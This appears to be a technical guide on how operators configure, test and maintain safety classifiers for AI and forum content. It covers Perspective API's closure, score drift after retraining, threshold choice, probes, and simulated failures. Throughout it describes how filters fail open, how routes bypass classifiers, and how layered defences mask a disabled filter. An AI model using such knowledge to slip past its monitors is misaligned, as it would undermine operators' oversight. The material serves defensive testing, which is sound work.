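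| Deployer's resources | Mechanisms rated adequate | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 of 20 | All seven enforcement mechanisms, customer identification, signed tool calls |
| Medium | 2 of 20 | Signed tool calls, hardware attestation |
| High | 0 of 20 | None |

Output filtering is adequate against a deployer with few resources, who must use a provider's service and accept its filters. It is inadequate against a deployer with medium or greater resources, who can run the model itself and disable the filter. Against a state, 17 mechanisms are inadequate, and only signed tool calls, hardware attestation and limits on the number of requests are partially effective.

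The two mechanisms that hold up at medium resources both use cryptography. With signed tool calls, the provider signs the model's requests to use tools, so that someone can later check that they weren't altered. With hardware attestation, a protected part of the computer's processor certifies which code it ran, and an outsider can verify the certificate. A signature on a tool call doesn't prove that a safety classifier examined anything. Attestation could in principle prove that the classifier ran, if the certified code included it, but none of the four suppliers offered attestation for calls to their models. Ansari's rating assumes that they will soon offer it.

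The ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second person independently rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one point on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted for more and 0.53 when all counted equally. Seven ratings are too few for a firm estimate, as Ansari acknowledges, and the check didn't cover the ratings against adversaries in the table above.

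Some of the ratings are probably too pessimistic for separate classifiers. Ansari rates output filtering as inadequate against a person with medium resources who retrains the model, because retraining can remove its learned refusals. But a classifier that the provider runs outside the model keeps working after retraining, unless that person also controls the provider's platform. Ansari points this out but deliberately gives the whole mechanism the lower rating.

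A regulator who requires a deployer to use a safety classifier needs to know who runs it. If a cloud provider runs it, the provider's records can show whether it was on. If the deployer runs it, the regulator has to inspect the deployer's system or rely on what the deployer reports, at least until suppliers offer attestation that covers the classifier.

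## Depending on another company's classifier

An operator can lock every setting in its own application and still lose protection, because the classifier's supplier can retrain it or shut it down. Google has retrained Perspective API, one of the most widely used safety classifiers, and will shut it down at the end of 2026.

### Perspective API and its closure

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective in 2017 as a free service that scores text for "toxicity". Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Perspective also gives separate scores for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on someone's identity.

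By February 2021 the service was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). The New York Times used the scores to decide which comments its moderators should read first and to approve those most likely to pass. The gaming platform FACEIT used them to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human moderator. Jigsaw's *Case Studies* also describes Coral, commenting software that more than 200 sites in 21 countries use. Coral warned people before they posted, and in a controlled study with the newspaper publisher McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment in response. In Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman said that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used the service, to measure the toxicity of their models' output and to remove harmful text from training data.

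Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will run until 31 December 2026 and Jigsaw won't offer direct migration support. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. It considered requests for access or higher usage limits only until February 2026. Users therefore had at least ten months' notice, but an operator who now wants to score a large archive before the closure can't request a higher limit.

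Discourse, which makes forum software, offered an official Perspective plugin with two thresholds. If a post scores above the first, which the guide suggests setting at about 0.85, the plugin asks the author whether they really want to submit it. If a published post scores above the second, for which the guide suggests 0.9, the plugin flags it for moderators. Discourse staff have been contacting customers who used the plugin and directing them to Discourse's "workflows", where a cheap "Decision model" can do the same job. One administrator noticed Perspective's closure only while disabling the plugin. Another had tried an older language model and found it inadequate for their community, and staff advised trying the current version.

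The plugin flags posts after publication, so if a forum never replaces it, posts will presumably still appear in January, but without any flags. The forum would then be failing open permanently, and moderators might mistake the empty queue for good behaviour. The plugin's mode for scoring existing posts also turns off the checking of new ones, so an administrator who uses it to score old posts before the closure will leave new posts unchecked while it is on.

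### What researchers learned from relying on it

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) identified 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 used it to measure online discussion, and 29 used it to filter training data. The remaining 18 critiqued it.

Jigsaw retrained the classifier without giving users version numbers they could pin or a full record of changes. The published documentation also did not mention that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so a forum post that began politely and became abusive in its third paragraph could get a low score. Scores also varied by language. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. *Toxic Bias*, by Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, found that Perspective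 rated German text as more toxic than it should have.

Errors were especially hard to notice when researchers used Perspective several times in one project. If they used it to filter a model's training data and then to grade the model, they couldn't tell from the final score what the filter had wrongly removed.

Hartmann and colleagues propose that researchers build and govern their own tools, and set out ten requirements for them:

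- The five technical requirements are citable versions, a clear statement of what the tool measures, the ability to take context into account, scores that reflect how far people agree, and separate results for each language.
- The five for governance are independence from any company, open models and data, a definition of toxicity developed with the communities it affects, outside audits, and more than one source of funding.

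They ask Jigsaw to release its models and labelling guidelines or to support a successor. As a precedent for an orderly handover, they cite Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models that began at Meta. Meta transferred it to the non-profit MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. In the meantime, they have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Perspective doesn't disclose its version, so they could record only when they scored each text, between May and August 2026.

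The paper concludes that no available classifier offers both fixed versions and a clear statement of what it measures. This may be too harsh on OpenAI's moderation service. The paper criticizes it for offering only a "latest" name, but OpenAI's reference also lists a dated one. The researchers didn't test any replacements or estimate the cost of a new tool. They also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, so a supplier with fewer documented faults may simply have disclosed less.

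A researcher may have to reproduce a score from 2021, while an operator such as a forum mainly needs to catch current abuse. Retraining the classifier can help the forum if someone checks whether its threshold still suits the new scores.

### When the scores move and the threshold doesn't

Suppose the messaging service from the worked example blocks messages at a threshold of 2.5, and its supplier introduces a retrained classifier whose scores are all half a point lower. The new classifier ranks messages exactly as the old one did, but the service now blocks only messages that the old one would have scored at 3.0 or higher. Recall falls from 50% to 31%, and about 3,460 harmful messages get through each day instead of 2,500.

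Wrongful blocks fall from about 6,200 a day to 1,300, so customers complain less. The configuration still contains the value 2.5, so an auditor who compares it with last month's copy finds no change.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much Perspective's scores had changed. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had chosen the sentences in 2020 so that each quarter of Perspective's scale contained the same number. The number of sentences scoring 0.75 or more had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228.

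The creators had also split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic", fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, although the paper gives it as 49%. Scores for threats shifted about twice as far as those for toxicity, so an operator with a threshold for each category would have had to adjust them separately.

Ordinary traffic would probably have shown a smaller fall, because the sample contained only the quarter of sentences that the 2020 classifier had scored highest. Those high scores were sometimes mistakes, and a retrained classifier would correct some of them. The score for a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for one about arthropods dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores rose sharply for some sentences containing unusual compounds of swear words. A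 forum with a fixed threshold may well have benefited from these updates, but it couldn't have known that from the falling number of flags.

The changes also affected published comparisons of language models. HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time, had scored the output of 37 models with Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output in April 2023, the main toxicity figure changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd, where first is the least toxic. HELM's toxicity results were then only about six months old. In another case, a method for making models less toxic had a published worst-case toxicity of 33.2%, but rescoring a few months later gave 23.6%. The researchers found no announcement that explained the drop. Jigsaw had a mailing list for updates but said it couldn't notify users of every one.

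OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns that policies relying on the category scores may need recalibration over time. For most operators, that means choosing their thresholds again. Kivlichan promised in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* that scores would be significantly more consistent across future versions. If so, the adjustments should be small. But OpenAI's published evaluations date from the model's release in September 2024 and don't cover newer models or datasets, so developers need their own labelled examples to check this.

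A customer who suspects that a classifier was changed without notice may not be able to confirm it. In an unverified report, *Content Filter Severity Downgrade*, jaehyung1.lee (2026) wrote that Azure OpenAI's filter had previously blocked certain Korean inputs as high-severity violence but now rated them low and let them through, and that nobody had changed the filter's settings. One input asked for the latest technology news and another for news about Yemen, so the new ratings look more like a correction than a fault. The customer asked whether Microsoft had changed the classifier and whether it kept a change history. A Microsoft moderator supplied filter settings that blocked the inputs and reported that the customer considered the case resolved, but didn't say in the public reply whether the classifier had changed.

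### Replacing a classifier

In an invented example, a forum receives 100,000 posts a month, of which 2,000 are harmful. Another company runs the forum's current classifier and is about to shut it down. At a threshold of 0.80, that classifier flags 1,500 of the harmful posts and 980 harmless ones.

The forum's staff should first compare what the two classifiers measure. OpenAI's moderation service, for instance, has 13 categories but none for profanity or general rudeness, so a forum that used Perspective to discourage rude comments may find no matching score. Some OpenAI categories, including harassment and hate, cover only text. If a user posts an image alone, the service returns 0 for those categories, which the forum's code could wrongly treat as a clean result.

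The staff then need labelled examples from their own forum. With 400 harmful examples, they can estimate a recall of 75% to within about four percentage points. With 100, the margin is more than eight points. A random sample would need 20,000 posts to contain 400 harmful ones, so the staff can save work by labelling a larger share of high-scoring posts than of low-scoring ones, then weighting each group by its share of the traffic. The weighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise. The staff still need to label some low-scoring posts, because those include the harmful ones that the classifiers miss.

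People have to decide the labels, because if the forum treated the old classifier's decisions as correct, the new one would be marked wrong whenever it caught something the old one had missed.

Next, the forum sends the same posts to both classifiers, with the new one in annotate-only mode, and saves both sets of scores. Perspective's users have to do this before the service closes.

To choose a threshold, the staff sort the harmful examples by their new score, from highest to lowest. If they want a recall of 75% and have 400 equally weighted examples, the threshold is the 300th score on the list. They should check the threshold on examples they didn't use to choose it. The old classifier's recall is a convenient target, but the forum can aim higher if that classifier was missing too much.

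| Classifier and threshold | Posts flagged | Harmful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, at 0.80 | 2,480 | 1,500 | 980 | 75% |
| New, at 0.80 (same number) | 1,392 | 1,000 | 392 | 50% |
| New, at 0.62 (same number of flags) | 2,480 | 1,300 | 1,180 | 65% |
| New, at 0.50 (same recall) | 3,656 | 1,500 | 2,156 | 75% |

If the forum copies the old number, 500 more harmful posts get through each month. Precision rises from 60% to 72%, so moderators may think the new classifier is better.

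Matching the number of flags keeps the moderators' workload the same, and a chart of daily flags will show no change. But 200 more harmful posts get through because the new classifier is worse at ranking this forum's posts. The chart would look the same if the new classifier were better and caught more harmful posts, so only the labelled examples can show which has happened.

Matching recall produces about 1,180 more flags a month, which take about ten hours to review at 30 seconds each. The forum can accept the extra work, settle for a lower recall, or try another classifier.

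Some suppliers help with this calculation. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, ran a service called ORES that scored edits for damage. Wikimedia's *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* explains how a tool could request from ORES the threshold that would catch 90% of damaging edits. Halfak (2017), in *New models coming to ORES*, pointed out that tools could read such thresholds automatically, so nobody had to update them by hand for each new model. In three sets of figures for English Wikipedia, the threshold for catching about 90% of damaging edits was 0.173, 0.148 and 0.093. A tool with a fixed threshold of 0.173 would have caught less than 90% in the last two. An operator should still check a supplier's figure on local examples, since the supplier's test data may be quite different from the forum's posts.

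Matching overall recall can hide a loss in one category. Suppose 500 of the forum's 2,000 harmful posts are threats and the rest are insults. The old classifier caught 450 threats and 1,050 insults, while the new one, at a threshold of 0.50, catches 350 threats and 1,150 insults. Both catch 1,500 posts, but the new one misses 100 more threats. The forum could set a lower threshold for threats if the new classifier scores them separately. It should also compare the two classifiers' results in each language its members use.

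*Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) documents this pattern in six updates to commercial AI services, three that label images and three that answer questions. It reports 63 cases in which an update improved performance overall but made it worse for a recognisable group of inputs. Google's image service, for example, became slightly more accurate overall between 2020 and 2022, but its accuracy at identifying people in black-and-white photographs fell by 17.7 percentage points. None of these services was a safety classifier, but a retrained safety classifier could plausibly become better at detecting insults and worse at detecting threats.

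When the results are acceptable, the forum can let the new classifier act on a small share of posts and then on all of them, keeping the old one available for as long as its supplier runs it. Staff should record the new classifier's version, the threshold, the test results and the date. When the supplier announces an update, they can reuse the labelled examples, adding recent posts to keep the set current.

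### A hosted service or a model of one's own

Operators who run a classifier themselves don't risk having another company retrain it without notice or suddenly shut it down. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* covers a guard model that anyone can download, and existing copies would still work if OpenAI stopped supporting it. Hartmann and colleagues recommend downloadable models with clear versions for new research projects, but warn that people rarely carefully track versions of a guard model's written policy.

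A classifier that never changes also keeps its mistakes. In 2020, Perspective scored a harmless sentence about an Indian maker of internet-connected devices at 0.77 and a headline about a fall in the price of Bitcoin at 0.85. By 2023, the updated classifier scored them at 0.01 and 0.10. Anyone who had been able to freeze the 2020 version would still have been flagging discussions of new technology. An old classifier may also miss new slurs and coded insults.

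The supplier of a hosted service can correct such mistakes for all its customers at once, and usually has more data and specialist staff than a single forum could afford. Perspective covered 18 languages, while Detoxify, a popular free alternative that operators can run themselves, covers seven. Detoxify's developers trained it on Jigsaw's public datasets, so it also reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on a representative day of Twitter posts, in which Perspective detected hate speech poorly but did better than classifiers from academic researchers.

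For a small forum with no engineers, a hosted service is probably the better choice, as long as someone tests it regularly on labelled posts. An organisation that must explain a decision years later, such as a court or a regulator's research unit, has a stronger reason to keep a fixed copy of its classifier. Larger operators can use a hosted classifier for daily work and keep a model of their own as a tested replacement, but they would have to choose a threshold for each and keep both up to date.

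### Terms to ask a supplier for

A contract can't stop a supplier from ever changing its product, but it can give the customer time to adapt. These terms would help:

- The supplier lets customers stay on a named version for a stated period. Without an end date in the contract, it could withdraw the version at short notice.
- It announces changes in advance and lets customers test the new version before it becomes the default. Google Cloud's *Service announcements* (2021) gives an example from text recognition. Google warned that the distribution of confidence scores would change and gave customers 90 days to try the new model.
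- It keeps a change log with results for each category and language. "General improvements" would be little use to a forum worried about threats in German.
- Customers may export and keep their scores, with the date and version, and use them to test a replacement. They may not need to keep the text with the scores. Hartmann and colleagues published record identifiers instead of the texts themselves, which limits the spread of abusive or personal material.
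- The supplier gives a minimum notice period before closure and keeps the full service running during it, including higher usage limits for customers who need to rescore old content.

Wikimedia provided much of this for free. About a month before a breaking change to ORES in 2017, it published an explanation, ran the old and new versions side by side, and planned to contact the developers of tools it knew relied on the service.

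Customers of a free service often can't negotiate any of these terms, but they can save their scores as they go and keep a set of labelled examples. Both take little effort while the old classifier is running. After the service closes, a forum can still label old posts, but it can compare the new classifier only with the scores it saved.

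## Testing for configuration failures before release

Testing classifiers on labelled posts shows a forum how well each one separates harmful posts from harmless ones. It doesn't show whether the forum's software sends every post to the classifier or acts on the result. Public benchmarks, which are standard sets of labelled examples, have the same limit. A tester sends each example straight to the classifier and compares the result with the label, so the application's routes, time limits and other settings aren't tested.

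Suppose a messaging service uses a classifier with 95% recall on a benchmark. If a fifth of the harmful messages take a route that isn't connected to the classifier, the service catches 95% of the other four-fifths, or 76% overall. If someone also leaves the filter in annotate-only mode, the service blocks none, but the benchmark result is still 95% in both cases.

*Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) documents 18 faults of this kind in software for building language-model applications. Developers had already fixed all of them, so Liao could run the software as it was before and after each fix. In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a check for forbidden text patterns correctly returned a match, but the answer still went through because no code used the match to block it. A benchmark of that check would have shown no error. Ordinary software tests can also miss these faults. Liao ran such tests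 on five of the 18 cases, and they passed every time.

### Comparing the settings, then their effects

The easiest test is a program that compares the live settings with a file that reviewers have approved. The file needs a value for every setting, including those the operator never changed. If the file omits a threshold because the supplier's default was good enough, the program will miss any later change to that default, such as the one Google made for Gemini. Where several policies combine, the program should read the final result, such as the "effective policy" that AWS calculates for each account.

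This comparison can't detect a retrained classifier or a route that bypasses the filter. The approved file may also contain a mistake, for example if the reviewers thought "high" meant strict.

*Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares the effects of settings instead of their values. It runs a temporary copy of a web application with the old settings and then with the new ones, and lists every request that changed from denied to allowed, or the reverse. In one case, an administrator added database files to a website, along with a rule to block public access to names ending in ".sql". The rule didn't cover a compressed file ending in ".sql.gz", so anyone could download it. The tool's list shows that this file is accessible, although the rule itself looks reasonable.

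An operator can test a safety filter in the same way, by running a day's stored messages through the old and new settings in a test environment. If the messaging service from the worked example raised its threshold from 2.5 to 3.5, the outcome would change for about 7,700 messages a day, about 1,700 of them harmful. A reviewer who read 100 of these 7,700 messages would find about 22 harmful ones, but a random sample of 1,000 passed messages was too small to show a difference between the two thresholds.

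Replaying past messages requires storing them, which the operator may have privacy reasons not to do. It also tests only content that people have already sent. When Xiang and colleagues tested changes on five deployed systems, replaying past requests revealed at most 80% of the effects, while generating every combination of user, file and action revealed all of them. Operators can't generate every possible message, so they also need their own test content.

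### Known-answer probes

A known-answer probe is a test item whose correct verdict is known. It doesn't have to be offensive. Liao's probes included an invented password and the name of a forbidden tool. An operator could add a made-up word to the filter's blocklist and send it through every route. Wherever the word gets through, the filter is not connected or not blocking. Using a made-up word spares staff from handling abusive material, but it doesn't test whether the classifier recognises threats, which requires real examples in each category.

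For the school's homework helper, the routes might include typed questions, uploaded files, photographs, voice transcripts, retrieved web pages and tool results. Answers may reach pupils all at once or as a stream. A tester should send probes through each route in every language the pupils use. The tester should send them from the application's own account, because an administrator's account may have different permissions. AWS tells administrators to confirm that roles with restricted permissions can call an enforced guardrail.

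Each probe should appear only in the place under test. If a tester puts the same forbidden text in both the message and the attachment, the filter may catch it in the message, and the test will pass even if the filter never reads attachments. In one of Liao's cases, a program detected a forbidden tool call nested inside a message but ignored it because the software had marked only the outer message as awaiting a decision. A probe in the outer message would not have revealed the fault.

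Liao groups the 18 faults by where the connection broke:

- In five, the evidence or a label it needed was somewhere the check didn't look.
- In five, the check returned the right result but the software didn't act on it.
- In four, the software held two versions of the same information, and the check used the wrong one.
- In four, the content arrived in a new kind of request or stream, or only after the check had run.

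The test set should include harmless probes too, because a gateway that rejects every request would pass a test that used only harmful ones. Bedrock rejects every request when a central policy contains a malformed guardrail identifier.

### When the model refuses first

When a tester sends the homework helper a plainly harmful question and gets a refusal, the tester can't tell whether the filter blocked the question or the filter was off and the model declined to answer. If the model by itself refuses 98% of such questions, there is a 67% chance (0.98 to the power of 20) that 20 of them produce no harmful answer with the filter off. The model's refusals can therefore hide a broken filter, especially when the test questions are blatantly harmful, because models refuse those most reliably.

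Other defences can also mask one another. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026) compares a system with no defences, with refusals alone, with usage limits alone, and with everything on. The tests produced 12 jailbreak findings without defences and none with refusals alone. Usage limits alone removed all the findings of excessive consumption, as expected, but also removed all nine findings of leaked sensitive information. With everything on, there were no findings of any kind, so nobody could tell from that result whether each defence was working.

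A test therefore has to check the filter's own result. According to Microsoft, Azure OpenAI returns an error with the code "content_filter" when it blocks a prompt. A refusal written by the model arrives as an ordinary answer. Bedrock includes the enforced guardrail's assessment in the response.

Tests also need to check what the application does, because it may not act on the filter's verdict. Liao checks separately whether the filter recognised the probe and whether the software took the intended action. In the NeMo case, the filter recognised the probe but the software didn't block it.

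Testers can remove the masking by replacing the language model with a stand-in, a small program that always returns the same text. For the input check, the stand-in returns a harmless sentence such as "The question reached the model." If a harmful probe gets that reply, the filter didn't block the probe. For the output check, the stand-in returns the probe. This is also easier than getting a well-behaved model to write something harmful. A few probes should still go through the complete system, because *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of software incidents, found that test environments often don't reproduce everything in the live environment.

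### How many probes are enough

Suppose a filter normally catches 95% of harmful items, and a tester sends it 20 that nobody has used before. If each item has the same chance r of being caught, independently of the others, the number caught follows a binomial distribution:

P(exactly k caught) = C(20, k) × r^k × (1 − r)^(20 − k)

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from 20. If the tester raises an alarm when the filter catches 15 or fewer, the chance of an alarm is the sum of the probabilities from k = 0 to 15. At the normal recall of 95%, this is 0.26%, so false alarms are rare. If recall has fallen to 60%, the chance of an alarm is 95%. If it has fallen to 80%, the chance is only 37%, so the tester will probably miss a fault that has quadrupled the number of harmful items getting through.

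| Probes | Alarm if the filter catches | False alarms at 95% recall | Detects a fall to 80% | Detects a fall to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 or fewer | 0.26% | 37% | 4% |
| 50 | 42 or fewer | 0.32% | 81% | 12% |
| 100 | 87 or fewer | 0.15% | 97% | 20% |
| 200 | 180 or fewer | 0.27% | over 99.9% | 53% |

A tester who uses 50 probes instead of 20 is more than twice as likely to detect a fall to 80%. A fall to 90% is much harder to detect, even though it doubles the number of misses. The tester would need roughly 500 probes to detect it 95% of the time with a similar rate of false alarms.

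A total can also hide a route that has no protection. Suppose the tester sends two probes down each of ten routes, and the filter isn't connected to one of them. That route will produce two misses, but the alarm requires five, and the chance of at least three more among the other 18 probes is about 6%. It would be better to send three probes down each route, 30 in all, and raise an alarm if all three get through on any one route. This always detects the unconnected route. On a working route, the filter has a 0.05³ chance of missing all three probes, so the false-alarm rate across ten routes is only about 0.1%.

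The calculations assume varied probes. Testing 20 rewordings of one threat provides little more information than testing one, because the classifier will probably treat them all alike. Reusing a fixed set also changes the calculation. If the filter caught all 20 fixed probes last week and misses two today, something has probably changed, even though two misses in 20 new items would be unremarkable. A fixed set is useful for detecting changes, but measuring current recall requires new examples.

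### Probes near the threshold

Blatant probes can't detect a moderate change to a threshold. In the worked example, a message that scores 5 is blocked at thresholds of both 2.5 and 3.5, but raising the threshold from 2.5 to 3.5 reduces recall on ordinary harmful messages from 50% to 16%.

To detect the change, a tester needs one probe that scores slightly below the threshold and one slightly above it, such as 2.4 and 2.6. The filter should pass the lower one and block the higher one. If it passes both, either the threshold has risen or the classifier now gives lower scores, and the tester can tell which from the scores. If it blocks both, it has become stricter. Each category with its own threshold needs its own pair. For a service that returns severity levels, the tester can use one example from each side of the blocking level, such as a low and a medium one for Azure's default.

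Some guard models give nearly all their scores close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to find examples that score near the threshold. The tester can then replace the classifier with a stand-in that returns chosen scores, such as 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 for a threshold of 0.80. The result for 0.80 shows whether the code blocks scores "at or above" the threshold or only "above" it. If the code blocks 0.79 and passes 0.81, the comparison is reversed. This method tests the application's code but not the real classifier.

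### Weakening a setting on purpose

A team can find gaps in its tests by weakening one setting at a time in a test environment with no real users. If every test still passes, the team needs another test for that setting. The table applies this to the messaging service.

| Deliberate change | Settings comparison | Blatant probes | Probes near the threshold | Simulated timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
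| Threshold up from 2.5 to 3.5 | Detects it | Miss it | Detect it | Misses it |
| Filter in annotate-only mode | Detects it | Detect it | Detect it | Misses it |
| Code that skips uploaded files | Misses it | Detect it if sent as files | Detect it if sent as files | Misses it |
| Classifier scores half a point lower | Misses it | Miss it | Detect it | Misses it |
| Code that delivers messages after a timeout | Misses it | Miss it | Miss it | Detects it |

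For ordinary software, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures*, developed "ctests", which run a program's tests with the settings that are about to go live instead of the default or invented settings that tests normally use. They converted thousands of existing tests from five large data systems into ctests and tried them on 64 real failures caused by configuration changes. The ctests detected 51, and small manual edits to some of them raised the total to 62.

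The researchers then introduced 1,055 configuration errors of their own, and the tests missed 300 of these. In 184 cases, no test triggered the effect of the error. In another 42, a test triggered the effect but didn't check for it. The remaining 74 errors had no visible effect because the software corrected or hid them.

Running tests with the live settings carries over well to safety filters, but the high detection rate on real failures probably doesn't. Of the 62 failures that the tests detected, 58 caused the software to report an error, one made it hang, and only three were detected because a test checked the program's behaviour and found it wrong. A threshold of 3.5 is a valid number that causes no error, so a safety filter's tests have to rely almost entirely on checking behaviour. *Misconfiguration prevention and error cause detection for distributed-cloud applications* (2024) also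 warns that ctests are only as good as the underlying tests, and that writing them all from scratch takes a lot of work. That work is manageable for a filter with a dozen settings.

### Simulating failures

A customer can't ask Microsoft to break its filter for an afternoon. The tester can instead put a stand-in between the application and the supplier, and have it return the following:

- a normal verdict just before the time limit, and another just after it
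- a server error, or no reply
- Azure's documented reply for unfiltered content
- a reply with the success status 200 but no ratings, or with one category missing
- text that the application's code can't read
- several answers to one request, with only the second one blocked
- a stream in which the notice of a blocked answer arrives with the last piece
- part of an answer together with a notice that the filter blocked it, which Microsoft says can occasionally happen with long responses

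For each reply, the tester sends one harmful and one harmless message and checks what the user receives. Neither should arrive if the operator has chosen to fail closed, and both should arrive if it has chosen to fail open. When failing open, the log should record that the messages had no verdict, because recording them as "safe" would conceal the failure. The tester then restores normal replies and checks that the application goes back to its main classifier.

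These tests should use copies of the supplier's actual replies as well as its documentation. In henry_coding101's case, the error was in a field with a different name from the one Microsoft now documents, so a test based only on the documentation would not have reproduced it.

### After an upgrade

An upgrade can break a filter even if nobody changes its settings. In *Test Selection for Unified Regression Testing*, Wang, Lian and colleagues point out that teams usually test new code with the default settings while the live system uses others, so code can pass every test and then fail in use. Their method tests new code with both the default and the live settings. It skips tests that a change can't affect, which made testing about 3.6 times faster on average. A safety filter usually has few enough tests to run them all.

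*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of tests and running it after any change to the model or its supplier, the prompt templates, or the way the application ranks retrieved documents, and after major updates to those documents. The tests check for problems such as weaker refusals but allow the wording of answers to vary. Teams using a safety filter should also run the tests after any change to the classifier, the guard model's written policy, or any gateway or software library that carries content between them.

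*LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a case in which automatic tests caught a faulty prompt update. The update removed a reminder about a firm rule, and the rate of policy violations in the tests rose from 0.00 to 0.12. The team then reversed the change.

One successful run after an upgrade may not show that an application still works reliably. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by one version of Anthropic's Claude passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next. The researchers suspected an unannounced change to the supplier's systems, but their trial was small and manual, and language models can also give different answers by chance. Repeating the test several times each day would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

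When an upgrade adds new ways to send content, someone has to read the release notes and write probes for them, as well as rerun the old probes. Eight of Liao's 18 cases involved a newly supported kind of content or request that an existing policy should have covered. The old probes would have kept passing because they tested only the old routes.

### Searching for a good configuration automatically

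Software can also use test results to choose the settings. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* tried this in December 2025 with a small Mistral model. Four safety instructions, each on or off, and three filter modes gave 48 configurations. The experiment first tested all 48 on 50 requests for malicious code, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless prompts. A search program called Optuna then ran 24 trials with ten prompts of each kind, using earlier results to choose each new configuration. The full test took 7,200 prompts. The search took 720, plus 750 to retest its five best configurations.

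The search found configurations about as good as the best from the full test, in roughly an eighth of the time. It ranked them by a score with hand-picked weights: 40% each for malicious code and jailbreaks, and 10% each for delay and for harmless prompts whose answers were rated harmful. Even the best configurations gave little protection from jailbreaks, which succeeded 98% of the time with no safeguards and at least 88% with the filter on.

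The paper's main example of the filter's benefit is that successful requests for malicious code fell from 24 out of 50 (48%) to 19 (38%) in "strict" mode, a difference that could easily be chance. The names of the modes are also misleading, because "mild" blocks more than "strict". "Mild" replaces answers that score 0.5 or more, while "strict" replaces only those that score 0.8 or more. Of the 15 combinations of instructions for which the published results allow a comparison, ten had fewer successful requests for malicious code in "mild" mode and only three had fewer in "strict" mode. Testing both modes with one answer scoring 0.6 and another scoring 0.9 would have exposed the confusing names, since "mild" would replace both answers and "strict" only the second.

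A more serious problem is that the same classifier filtered the answers and judged them. In "mild" mode, the filter had already substituted a refusal for every answer that scored 0.5 or more, yet the classifier still counted about 44% of the requests for malicious code as successful. If it used the same 0.5 cut-off to judge answers, the ones it counted as successful must have been refusals. The classifier may have rated these refusals as harmful because it scored each answer together with the malicious request. The paper acknowledges the general problem of using one classifier for both jobs. It also lists other limits: small samples, English-only prompts, two kinds of harm and single-exchange conversations.

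The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a search can save time than that the settings it chooses are safe. A search program optimises for the test's score, even where the test is wrong. An operator who uses such a program should have people, or at least a different classifier, judge the answers, then run known-answer probes on the winning configuration.

### Published guidance

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers of advanced AI models five steps: state what the safeguards must achieve, describe them, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. It recommends that outsiders help gather or assess the evidence. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* includes an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that the safeguards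 are good enough.

This guidance is about preventing deliberate misuse, but a school could adapt it. The school might require its homework helper to block sexual content on every route, and use the probe results for each route as evidence. The institute accepts tests of the safeguards either individually or together. The school needs both to find configuration faults, because a combined test can pass even when one filter is off.

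NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI suggests testing how data and content flow through a system, including the criteria for decisions. It also suggests testing fallback arrangements, which may include manual work, and regularly rehearsing the response to incidents involving a supplier's AI. These suggestions correspond fairly well to route probes and simulated failures. They don't specify how many probes to send or what result counts as a pass, so an operator must decide how large a fall in recall the tests need to detect.

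### How common the faults are

No study appears to measure how common misconfigured safety filters are. Liao looked for reproducible repairs and warns that the 18 cases don't show how often such faults occur. A random sample of 55 accepted code changes produced no confirmed case, but it sampled software changes rather than filters in use.

The nearest figure comes from access control, where Xiang and colleagues tested 193 publicly shared configurations of popular web applications and found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of them. Maintainers had confirmed 54 of the vulnerabilities and fixed 44. These were ready-made packages that anyone could download, so a company's live settings may be better or worse. The study also suggests why such faults can last. When a setting wrongly denies access, someone complains and an administrator changes it, but excessive access can go unnoticed until a review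 or a security incident. Safety filters have the same imbalance, so a count based on complaints or reported incidents would probably be too low. Sending the same set of probes to a random sample of live applications, with the operators' permission, would give a better estimate.

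## Noticing and reversing a bad setting in a running service

A filter can pass every test before release and still weaken a month later if someone edits a threshold, a supplier retrains the classifier or a developer adds a new route. The resulting fall in blocks and appeals looks the same as one caused by better user behavior.

### What to record

| Record | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of requests with a verdict, for each route | A route that skips the classifier; a filter that fails open |
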